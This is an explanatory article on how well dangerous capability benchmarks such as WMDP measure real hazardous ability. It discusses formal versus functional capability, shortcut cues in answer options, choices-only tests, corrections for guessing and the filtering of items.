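# Formal and functional capability in dangerous capability benchmarks

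## What formal and functional capability mean

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. An item is a single question, along with any answer options.

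Many dangerous capability benchmarks consist of questions about biology, chemistry or computer security, and a correct answer counts as evidence of a hazardous ability. But a model can answer correctly without being able to do anything useful with the answers, and it can score badly despite having the ability. Two terms help distinguish these cases. Formal capability is producing an answer that has the correct form or matches the answer key. Functional capability is reliably using the underlying ability to complete a task, across varied wordings and conditions.

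### WMDP and proxy knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) illustrates the problem well because it is public and its format is simple. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 multiple-choice items, of which 1,520 cover biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Every item has four options, so random guessing yields about 25% accuracy.

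In the standard set-up, the scoring software reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. The model doesn't write a reply. Carro and colleagues call this kind of format closed-ended, meaning that the model has to identify an answer from a given set rather than produce one, as an open-ended task would require.

The word "proxy" in the name refers to the knowledge the questions test, which is close to hazardous knowledge but safe to publish. It may be a precursor of the dangerous material, a neighbouring topic or a component. Li and colleagues chose this approach because a public list of questions on how to make a weapon would itself help somebody to make one.

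While writing the benchmark, the team removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and later used them as a private test. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, had similar accuracy on the private and published questions, both before and after unlearning, a procedure that alters a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge. This is decent evidence that a model which knows the published material tends to know the withheld material too. But it comes from only two models, and because both sets of questions are multiple-choice, it doesn't show what a model can do outside that kind of test.

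The benchmark's other purpose is to measure unlearning. The team's method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology items from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Researchers still use WMDP this way, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. This difference between having knowledge and being able to combine it is most of the distinction between formal and functional capability.

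The claim about low scores is less certain. The same team acknowledges that a model may contain more knowledge than its outputs show. To check, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. On the unlearned models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. That is reassuring about those models, but a model may score low for different reasons.

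Guessing also inflates scores in the middle of the scale. A model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses at random among the four options on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. Zephyr's 65.5% corresponds to a *k* of 54%, or less if the wording of the options helped it guess.

### The linguistic origin of the distinction

The two terms come from the study of language. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) separates formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and statistical patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Saying "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep" takes formal competence. Telling a fifteen-year-old that she can't go to a bar also takes functional competence, because the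 speaker has to know something about bars and draw a conclusion from her age.

One of their examples shows that a model can have formal capability without the matching functional capability. Language models handled the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" well, but when told that the syntax was better, they could have trouble concluding that the semantics was better too.

The main motivation for this distinction comes from neuroscience. In brain scans, a network of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people read, listen or speak, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, usually after a stroke, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence to argue against two inferences people make about AI: that a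 fluent system must think well, and that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

In 2024 they judged that models were close to human level in formal competence, at least in English, and patchy in functional competence. The judgment about functional competence is now dated. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, noted that intensive later training had markedly improved models' reasoning. The distinction doesn't depend on how well models perform, because the two kinds of competence would need different tests even if a model were strong in both.

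Hanna and colleagues also looked for the division inside the models. They studied five models of two to eight billion parameters on ten main tasks. Five were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit, they overwrote the activity everywhere else with activity from a misleading input. They kept the smallest circuit that still recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

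They then compared the circuits in two ways. One was overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The circuits for formal tasks should overlap much more than this if a model has a single language region like the brain's.

The other measure was whether one task's circuit could perform a different task, on a scale where 0 is the fully disrupted model and 1 is the intact one. Formal circuits reached a median of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits reached 0.14 on other functional tasks. When circuits were tested on tasks of the other type, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. So the study found no single region for language, but it did find some separation in what the circuits can do. This is weak evidence either way, because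 the effects are small and the models were small and had not been trained to be assistants.

Applying the two terms to hazardous ability extends Mahowald and colleagues' idea and moves the line between formal and functional. They count knowing a chemistry fact as functional, because it is not knowledge of language. In a benchmark, "form" also has to cover giving the right multiple-choice letter, producing the textbook sentence, and writing instructions with all the expected headings. The brain evidence does not support drawing the line there. Their warning still applies, however, that a model can produce correct-looking output without having a usable ability, so a tester has to check for the ability separately.

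### Having an ability and showing it

Linguists draw a separate distinction between competence, the ability a speaker has, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A model may fail at a task it is able to do, so one bad answer shows little about its competence. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions or allowing more attempts.

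*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) draws a similar distinction. A performance-oriented evaluation measures how well a system did on the test, while a capability-oriented one is meant to identify the property of the system that produced the result. If a system solves 80% of a set of mazes, nobody can tell whether that is impressive without knowing how hard the mazes were. "It reliably solves mazes up to this size" describes the system, and it stays true if the tester adds a hundred easy mazes. To make such a claim, the tester needs a good account of what makes one item harder than another, which is much less obvious for knowledge of biology than for mazes.

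Burden's view of what it takes to have a capability broadly matches an existing account, the conditional analysis of model capabilities. On this account, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model counts as trying when its output is best described as directed at doing that thing. This doesn't imply that the model has wishes or is conscious.

The condition explains why some failures and some successes should not count. When a model declines to answer, its output is directed at declining, so the missing answer is no evidence that the model lacks the ability. When a model picks an option because it is the longest of the four, its output is directed at finding the longest option, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model knows the biology or chemistry. Testers call features like option length shortcut cues, and some WMDP items contain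 them.

A model's answer can therefore have correct or incorrect form whether or not the model has the ability. A harmless example is the item "Why does jam keep longer than fresh fruit?", for which the answer key has "The sugar binds water that microbes need in order to grow." The ability being measured is advising people on how to keep preserves from spoiling. In a test of that ability, a cook says she wants to make jam with a third of the usual sugar and asks where to store the jars. Sound advice is to refrigerate them and finish them sooner.

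| | Ability present | Ability absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct form** | The model picks the right option. It also tells the cook to refrigerate the jars, however she words the question. | The model picks the right option because it is the longest, then tells the cook that the jars will keep for a year in a cupboard. |
| **Incorrect form** | The model advises the cook well, but answers the test item with a paragraph where the scoring program accepts only a letter. | The model picks "The sugar lets air into the fruit" and gives the cook bad advice too. |

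A benchmark score based on correct form doesn't show whether a model has the functional ability behind its answers. A model without that ability can still give the correct form by relying on shortcut cues, or it may state a principle correctly and then fail to apply it. If evaluators mistake correct form for ability, they raise a false alarm, and the developer may restrict a model that posed little danger. The opposite error, mistaking incorrect form for lack of ability, may lead the developer to release a hazardous model without safeguards.

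The table doesn't show that abilities come in degrees. A model might advise well on jam, less well on pickles and badly on cured meat. The table also describes only the model, not what a person manages to do with the model's help. Carro and colleagues exclude studies of assisted use from capability evaluation, because they usually involve human subjects and treat the system's assistance as an intervention whose effect researchers have to measure.

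### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or personality directly, so they need some reason to believe that a questionnaire measures it. The "construct" is the unobservable thing being tested, which in dangerous capability benchmarks is hazardous ability.

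Burden singles out two aspects of validity that matter for AI. Predictive validity is how well a measurement predicts later results. External validity is whether the conclusions still hold outside the test setting or for a different kind of subject. His example is a dog taking a written intelligence test. The test may work very well for people, but the dog will score zero even though dogs plainly have some intelligence. The dog belongs in the bottom left of the table.

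*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, offers evidence on how much attention benchmark designers pay to this. The review started with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an automated screening cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and coded them with a common questionnaire.

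Of the articles, 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concern something contested. Multiple choice is used for at least some items in 40.0% of the benchmarks, and 81.3% score at least partly by exact match with an answer key. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offer some evidence of construct validity.

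For dangerous capabilities, the most telling figure is probably that only 31.2% of the articles compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting. That comparison would show whether a score is evidence of how a model performs in actual use.

These percentages are somewhat rough. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of the articles reviewed twice, agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers language model benchmarks of every sort, so we can't judge WMDP in particular from it. WMDP does reasonably well in one respect, because Li and colleagues say plainly that it measures knowledge. The validity problem arises when a reader treats a knowledge score as a measure of the ability to cause harm.

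### Whether reliable correct answers are already an ability

A serious objection to the distinction is that a model that gives the right answer reliably enough has the ability, since it is unclear what else "ability" could mean. People cannot look into a colleague's head either, and they credit her with understanding because she keeps getting things right. It seems arbitrary to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

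In their position paper, *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue that people attribute understanding to others on the basis of observable behaviour, because doing so helps them predict what others will do next. They find the distinction between formal and functional capability useful but object to how researchers test for it. A person with aphasia can show thought without words, for instance by composing music, but the tests van Dijk and colleagues discuss reach a language model as text, so a tester can't easily tell how much of a success came from patterns in the wording. They also object to pass-or-fail tests, because human thinking is uneven and full of errors, yet nobody concludes that humans cannot think.

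Much of this is right, and it is consistent with the definition of functional capability. Under that definition, a model has a functional capability if it succeeds reliably across varied wordings and conditions, whatever produces the behaviour. So the disagreement is about what counts as reliable and what range of conditions a test has covered.

A model may answer 95 of 100 questions about preserving food correctly when they all share one format, and still do much worse when the tester rewords them. Mahowald and colleagues describe a case of this kind from ordinary language testing. Models seemed to judge reliably whether one sentence follows from another, but they could be relying on the words the two sentences had in common, and their performance could fall to chance once that pattern was removed. If a model kept succeeding through every change of wording, format and circumstance that a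 user might bring, the objection would be correct, because there would be no missing ability to identify.

Both sides recommend much the same remedy. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest running each item several times and paraphrasing it, so that an estimate rests on more than one output. Bean and colleagues advise including variations of items, because models are sensitive to minor changes in wording and human exams seldom repeat a question in different phrasings. Standard practice on WMDP is instead to keep the wording fixed. Li and colleagues standardised the prompts with a common software package because models are sensitive to them. This is useful for comparing models, but each score then describes behaviour under a single wording. The objection has little force on a test like that, because the test doesn't include the conditions under which formal and functional capability would differ.

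How reliable a model must be to pose a risk depends on the hazard. Suppose a model writes a working program once in twenty attempts. A user who can check each attempt with almost no effort, and who makes fifty of them, has about a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). For tasks on a computer, a model may therefore already matter at a success rate that most standards would call unreliable. The same rate would be of little use to most people if each failure took weeks of laboratory work.

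## How answer options reveal the correct answer

A multiple-choice item shows a model the correct answer alongside several wrong ones, and it is hard to write four options that look equally good to someone who doesn't know the subject. Shortcut cues let a model pick the correct answer without the ability the item should test. If a benchmark contains many of them, a model can score well above chance while knowing very little, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

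### Five shortcut cues

These four options come from an invented item about baking. The question is missing.

- A. To make the crust sweeter
- B. To make the crust softer
- C. To give the rising dough a chosen place to split, so that the loaf doesn't burst along one side
- D. To make the crust thinner

The correct answer to "Why do bakers slash the top of a loaf before baking it?" is C, and most people will pick it, including those who have never baked.

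C is the longest option by far. Correct answers are often longer than distractors (wrong options) because the writer has to add qualifications to make them strictly true. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used AI models to check test items against rules that educators follow when they write exams. It flagged uneven option length in 52% of the items sampled from HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday situation.

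C is also the most specific option, because it describes a mechanism. Specific options are usually longer, but they don't have to be. Shortening C to "To control where it splits" would remove the extra length and still leave it more specific than "To make the crust sweeter". Correct answers in WMDP may also tend to be more specific. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, used Claude Opus 4.1 to look for text patterns in the cybersecurity items on which a model's accuracy recovered most easily after unlearning. Claude's analysis suggested that the correct answers were often the most detailed ones, and that they described what a program does rather than a general idea.

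An option can stand out because the others share a feature, as when three options describe a change in the crust and the fourth does not. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from a school science test. The item asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct but also belongs in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle. This is only one item, but the change shows fairly directly that the model had reached the right answer by picking the odd one out.

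Another cue is wording that the correct option shares with the question. In the baking item, only option C repeats the word "loaf" from the question. Sondej and Yang discuss a WMDP cybersecurity item in which the question names a software setting and the correct answer more or less spells out the abbreviation in that name, so someone who had never used the software could match the two.

Finally, the position of the correct answer can be a cue. If C is correct on 35 of a benchmark's 100 items, a model that always answers C scores 35%. Testers can remove this cue by shuffling the options, but to remove the others, they have to rewrite the options or drop the item.

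### The choices-only test

The choices-only test shows a model the answer options but not the question, and counts how often it still picks the correct one. If the options contained no cues, accuracy would stay close to chance. The test detects length, specificity, odd ones out and position all at once. It can't detect wording shared with the question, so accuracy may be close to chance on a benchmark that still contains that cue.

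Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the test on four open models and three benchmarks: HellaSwag, MMLU, and ARC, which covers school science. To account for any imbalance in answer position, they compared each model with a majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer letter. The models beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs.

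The largest margin was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B picked the correct ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the situation it was supposed to complete. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed many of the correct answers.

The 2024 study also tested possible explanations, including that the models had memorised the answer key. It kept the question but made the four options identical, left them blank or removed them, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. Accuracy rose above the majority baseline only once, by a small margin.

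They then showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together. So the models were probably comparing options with one another, not just reacting to a suspicious word in a single option.

Those models are several generations old, but the effect persists in more capable ones. In their 2025 study of models that write out their reasoning before answering, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level test. Every model scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

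When models saw only the answer choices, reasoning improved their accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when they also saw the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

The results on Super GPQA, a difficult knowledge test, are more worrying. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered without reasoning, they scored about as well from the answer options alone as they did with the question included. Their ordinary scores may therefore reveal very little about whether they could answer the questions. The gap between the two scores widened when the models reasoned first, so the problem depends on how the tester runs the model as well as on the items. Balepur and colleagues told the models to use any strategy necessary, but they regard their choices-only rates as lower bounds because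 a better prompt might raise them.

### Cues in WMDP

The most detailed evidence about a dangerous capability benchmark comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether removing text about hazardous biology from a model's training data would keep the model from learning it. This required a measure of knowledge that cues would not distort, so O'Brien and colleagues audited the public WMDP biology items. Their set had 1,273 items, fewer than the 1,520 that Li and colleagues reported.

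Picking the longest option gives the correct answer on 46% of these items. A short program that counts characters can do this, with no knowledge of biology or even of English.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three models answered the same 405 items correctly, or 31.81% of the set. The researchers classed these as shortcut items and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. They also made a version of the test that scores each answer without listing the options.

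The number 405 is much higher than luck would produce. If each model had guessed at random and independently, the chance of all three getting an item right would be (1/4)³, which gives about 20 items out of 1,273. The models did better than random, so a fairer comparison uses their actual rates. If their successes had been independent of one another, they would have agreed on about 179 correct answers:

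1,273 × 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 ≈ 179

The actual figure is more than twice that, so the models tended to succeed on the same items. The results fit quite well with a simple account in which the options reveal the answer to all three models on about 31% of the items, and the models guess at random on the rest. All three would then be right on about 405 items, and each would score about 48%, a little below their actual scores.

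Subtracting the 405 shared successes from each model's total leaves choices-only rates of about 34%, 29% and 27% on the 868 items in the robust subset. These rates are much closer to chance, but the subset was selected using these same models, and a different model might use cues that these models did not.

The agreement doesn't show why the models succeeded. They may have used the same cues or known the same biology. Memorization of the benchmark is a less likely explanation for Llama 3.3, the best of the three, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

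O'Brien and colleagues next compared accuracy on the two groups of items, this time with the questions included. They tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they had trained themselves. They trained one on unfiltered data and the other two on data filtered to remove documents on hazardous biology, using a strong filter for one and a weaker filter for the other.

| Training data | All items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
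|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on the shortcut items than on the robust ones. O'Brien and colleagues take this as confirmation that exploitable patterns are common in the benchmark. The patterns probably explain part of the gap, but we can't safely attribute all of it to them, because the shortcut items may also be easier. A well-known fact is easier to recognise among four options, and also easier to recall without them.

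Some evidence from medical exams supports this caution. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 12 models only the options of exam items and had them reconstruct the questions. On ordinary multiple choice, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. The difference grew to 14.5 points when the models had to write their own answers without seeing the options, so cues in the options can't explain it. The reconstructed questions must have been easier or more familiar, and the same may be true of many of WMDP's shortcut items.

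There is much less evidence on answer length for WMDP's cybersecurity items. Sondej and Yang made a model unlearn the tested facts, then retrained it on different facts from the same field to see whether the lost accuracy would return. Accuracy rose on 21 items and did not rise on seven others. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 items but only one of the seven.

Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the recovered accuracy came from guessing. This is plausible, but the percentages represent only 11 of 21 items and one of seven. If length had nothing to do with recovery, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 9% of the time. They also kept only items whose correct answers were shorter than 60 characters, so the figures don't describe the cybersecurity items as a whole.

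### Correcting a score for guessing

The usual correction for guessing treats every guess as random. If the options contain cues, a model's guesses will be better than that, and the choices-only rate is a more realistic estimate of how good they are. With *s* as the model's score, *c* as its choices-only rate and *k* as the share of items it knows, the relation becomes:

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

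Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A score of 80% implies that the model has the knowledge to answer 73% of the items if *c* is 25%, but only 60% if *c* is 50%. The correction is larger at lower scores. For Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology items, raising *c* from 25% to 50% would lower the estimate from 54% to 31%. The 31% is an illustration rather than a finding about Zephyr, because the choices-only rates near 50% come from other, larger models.

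The formula assumes that *c* comes from the same model, under the same conditions. Using a *c* from other models gives inconsistent estimates for the unfiltered model in the audit. That model scored 52.79% on all the items, so a *c* of 50% would mean that it knew about 6% of them. It scored 43.20% on the robust items, which implies that it knew 24% of those if it otherwise guessed at random. The robust items it knew would then make up 16% of the full set, more than the 6% estimated for all the items. The most likely reason is that a model with 6.9 billion parameters is worse at reading cues than the three models that supplied the 50%.

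The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses. But a model may have partial knowledge that lets it rule out two options, or a false belief that leads it to a wrong answer every time. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark on neural network training, varied the number of options from one to ten and found that a know-or-guess curve fitted the accuracy of four models well. However, one of the five data points was the single-option case, where every model scores 100%, which makes a good fit easier to get.

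*Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It corrects scores for random guessing on 981 questions, once with their original five options and once with ten, using extra options taken from elsewhere. If the model always either knew the answer or guessed at random, the corrected score should have stayed about the same, but it fell from 92.1% to 81.2%. The study describes its correction as a reference transformation, not a validated estimate of knowledge, and the same caution applies to the version that uses the choices-only rate.

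The formula also assumes that the items a model doesn't know are as easy to guess as the rest. Suppose the options give away the answer on 40 of a test's 100 items, and a model has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others. Its choices-only rate will be 55%. If it knows 60 items, including all 40 of the easily guessed ones, it will get those 60 right and guess an average of 10 of the other 40, for a score of 70%. The formula then gives an estimate of 33%, although the model knows 60% of the items. If the 60 known items were instead the ones that the options don't give away, the model would score 100% and the estimate would also be 100%.

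The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's knowledge. It will tend to underestimate it if shortcut items are also the easier ones, as the medical exam results suggest.

### Whether choices-only success shows knowledge

Subtracting the choices-only rate also assumes that a model uses no relevant knowledge when it answers correctly without seeing the question. Researchers disagree about this. The model may have used exactly the knowledge that the item was supposed to test, although a common view is that it has found a flaw in the test.

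A model that sees only the options may recognise the one true statement. If the options are "Yeast feeds on salt", "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide", "Yeast needs sunlight" and "Yeast dies at room temperature", someone who knows about yeast can choose correctly without seeing the question. A model may also infer the question. A baker who reads "a chosen place to split" in the bread item will probably realise that it is about slashing loaves, and can then answer from experience. Other people pick the same option because it is long, and the choices-only test marks their answers correct too.

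In 2024, Balepur and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 could sometimes infer a question from its answer options. They had the model write a question to fit each set of ARC options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the model chose the correct answer and its question made sense with the options. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the original. None matched the original word for word, which is some evidence that the model wasn't just recalling the original questions.

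Newer models seem to be better at answering without seeing the question. In the 2025 study, researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models wrote while answering ARC items from the options alone. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options, noted what the options had in common or worked out what the question might be. When models tried to infer the question, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly.

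Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer. In one of several checks by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning alone which option a model had picked, more than 90% of the time. This shows that the reasoning was consistent with the answer, but the model could still have chosen the answer from a cue and then written a plausible justification. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning as soft evidence, which seems right.

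*BenchMarker* turns this argument into a procedure. Three strong models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question matches the original. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly and their guessed question does not match. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but only 6% of items counted as having shortcuts. Across the 12 benchmarks in the study, ten models averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. By contrast, the WMDP audit found a 30-point gap, but it counted every item that the models could solve from the options, whether or not they could infer the question.

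The 6% may be too low, though, because a model that had memorised an item could also restate its question. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. The problem affects current models too. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models they tested in September 2026 could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden medical questions from the options, but they say they can't tell whether the models remembered the questions or inferred them. GPT-5, the judge in *BenchMarker*, agreed with human annotators on only 82% of the items used to check it. None of the 12 benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities.

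The audit's filtered models offer some indirect evidence that the unfiltered model did not answer WMDP's shortcut items purely from cues such as length. If it had, removing biology documents from its training data should have made little difference to its score on them. The strong filter cut accuracy on the shortcut items from 73% to 49%, about half of the margin above chance, and also removed about half of the margin on the robust items. The weak filter removed about a third of the margin on the shortcut items and half on the robust ones.

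Knowledge of biology contributed a good deal to the score on the items that O'Brien and colleagues classed as shortcuts. It probably didn't account for the whole score, since even the model trained with the strong filter scored 14 points higher on those items than on the others. That gap could come from cues or from ordinary biology that the filter left in.

The two positions in this disagreement give a range for the corrected score. The formula should use the full choices-only rate if all choices-only success comes from cues, and the chance rate of 25% if all the success above chance comes from knowledge. For a model with a score of 80% and a choices-only rate of 50%, the share of items known would lie between 60% and 73% if the other assumptions hold.

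Even the upper figure describes knowledge that the model showed when the correct answer was among the options. Recognising a true statement in the list and inferring the question from it both require answer options, which a person asking a model for help with a real task doesn't supply.

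## Removing cues by filtering and rewriting questions

Multiple-choice tests are easy to run, and a program can score them exactly, so test designers often try to fix flawed items before abandoning the format. They may drop items that models solve from the options alone, rewrite the distractors, add more options, or pair questions so that a model has to answer both correctly. These changes usually lower scores. Lower scores are an improvement if they result from removing cues, but scores also fall when items become harder or more confusing.

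### Dropping items that models can guess

To filter a benchmark, a tester usually runs the choices-only test with one or more models and deletes the items they answer correctly. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes an older version called adversarial filtering, in which designers train a very simple model, such as one based only on which words appear, and omit the items it solves. O'Brien and colleagues used three much larger models to produce their robust subset of WMDP's biology items.

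A filter can only catch cues that the filtering models can use, and larger models seem to use more of them. When Balepur and colleagues ran the choices-only test in 2024 on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested whether a filter built with one model still works against a stronger one. It used 11,990 four-option questions about law, not weapons, from the exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. The country's judicial qualification commission published the questions with the official answers.

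Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the options of each item without the question and had it pick a letter, eight times per item with the options shuffled each time. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time overall. Ovcharov rejected an item if Haiku picked the correct option in five or more of the eight attempts, which would happen on 2.7% of items with random guessing. He also rejected items with fewer than six readable answers. The filter kept 8,128 items, or 67.8%.

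The cues were concentrated in a minority of items, which made filtering a promising repair. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas random guessing would produce fewer than one such item. Filtering worked for Haiku, which scored only 20.4% on the remaining items without the question. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%.

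The filter removed items with real cues. On a sample of 200 rejected items, 11 of the 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without seeing the question. However, the filter kept many items whose answers GPT-5.6 could guess but Haiku couldn't.

Length explains little of this, because always picking the longest option scores only 27.8% on the full set. Quotation from the law doesn't explain it either. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option, and this strategy answered only 12.8% of items correctly. A more likely explanation is that the wrong options often don't sound like real law. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct answer is "minor everyday transactions". A distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the civil code's wording, so someone who knows the code can reject it without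 seeing the question.

### Separating position habit from content

Some of the scores models get without seeing the question partly reflect a preference for one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the filtered items, and A was correct on 29% of them. It scored 29.2%, which looks like a small leak.

Ovcharov dealt with this by calculating the score each model would get from its position habit alone. The calculation multiplies how often the model picks each position by how often that position holds the correct answer, then adds the four results. Position can't explain the difference between this figure and the model's actual score.

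| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 24.0% | −0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

A further experiment on 400 of the filtered items removed the need for this calculation. It measured accuracy with the correct answer in position A, then B, then C, then D. A model that ignores the content of the options might pick A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 40%. Its accuracy would then be 10% when the correct answer is at A, 20% at B, 30% at C and 40% at D. These figures add up to 100% because the model always picks something, so their average is 25% whichever positions it prefers. Any average above 25% has to come from the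 content of the options.

Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position bias, scoring 12.2% when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. It averaged 35.7%, so it was also using content. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is within the range expected by chance.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the exam has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor from each item and asked models to reproduce it, which they could hardly do without having seen the exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the exam. However, when the question was withheld, they guessed the answers to those items no better than the answers to the others. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain most of the effect, although Ovcharov did not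 run this check on GPT-5.6.

### What carries over to hazard benchmarks

The study covers one legal exam and one filtering model, so it doesn't prove that filters on hazard benchmarks fail. But the reason for the failure isn't specific to law. A choices-only filter detects only the cues that the filtering model can use, and a better model might find others in the same options.

The robust subset of WMDP's biology items may have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the items with three models that are now old, and they kept items that only two of the three could guess. One of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, is also in the table above. It scored no better than chance from the options alone on items where GPT-5.6 scored more than twice the chance rate. It would probably also miss many of the cues in biology items that a current model can use.

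There are also reasons to expect a smaller leak in the WMDP subset. Always picking the longest option works far more often on WMDP's biology questions than on the legal ones, so more of WMDP's cues are crude enough for weaker models to find. A full legal proposition also gives a model more to judge than a single term or number. Whatever filtering was done, it makes sense to run the choices-only test on the model under evaluation and report the result next to its ordinary score.

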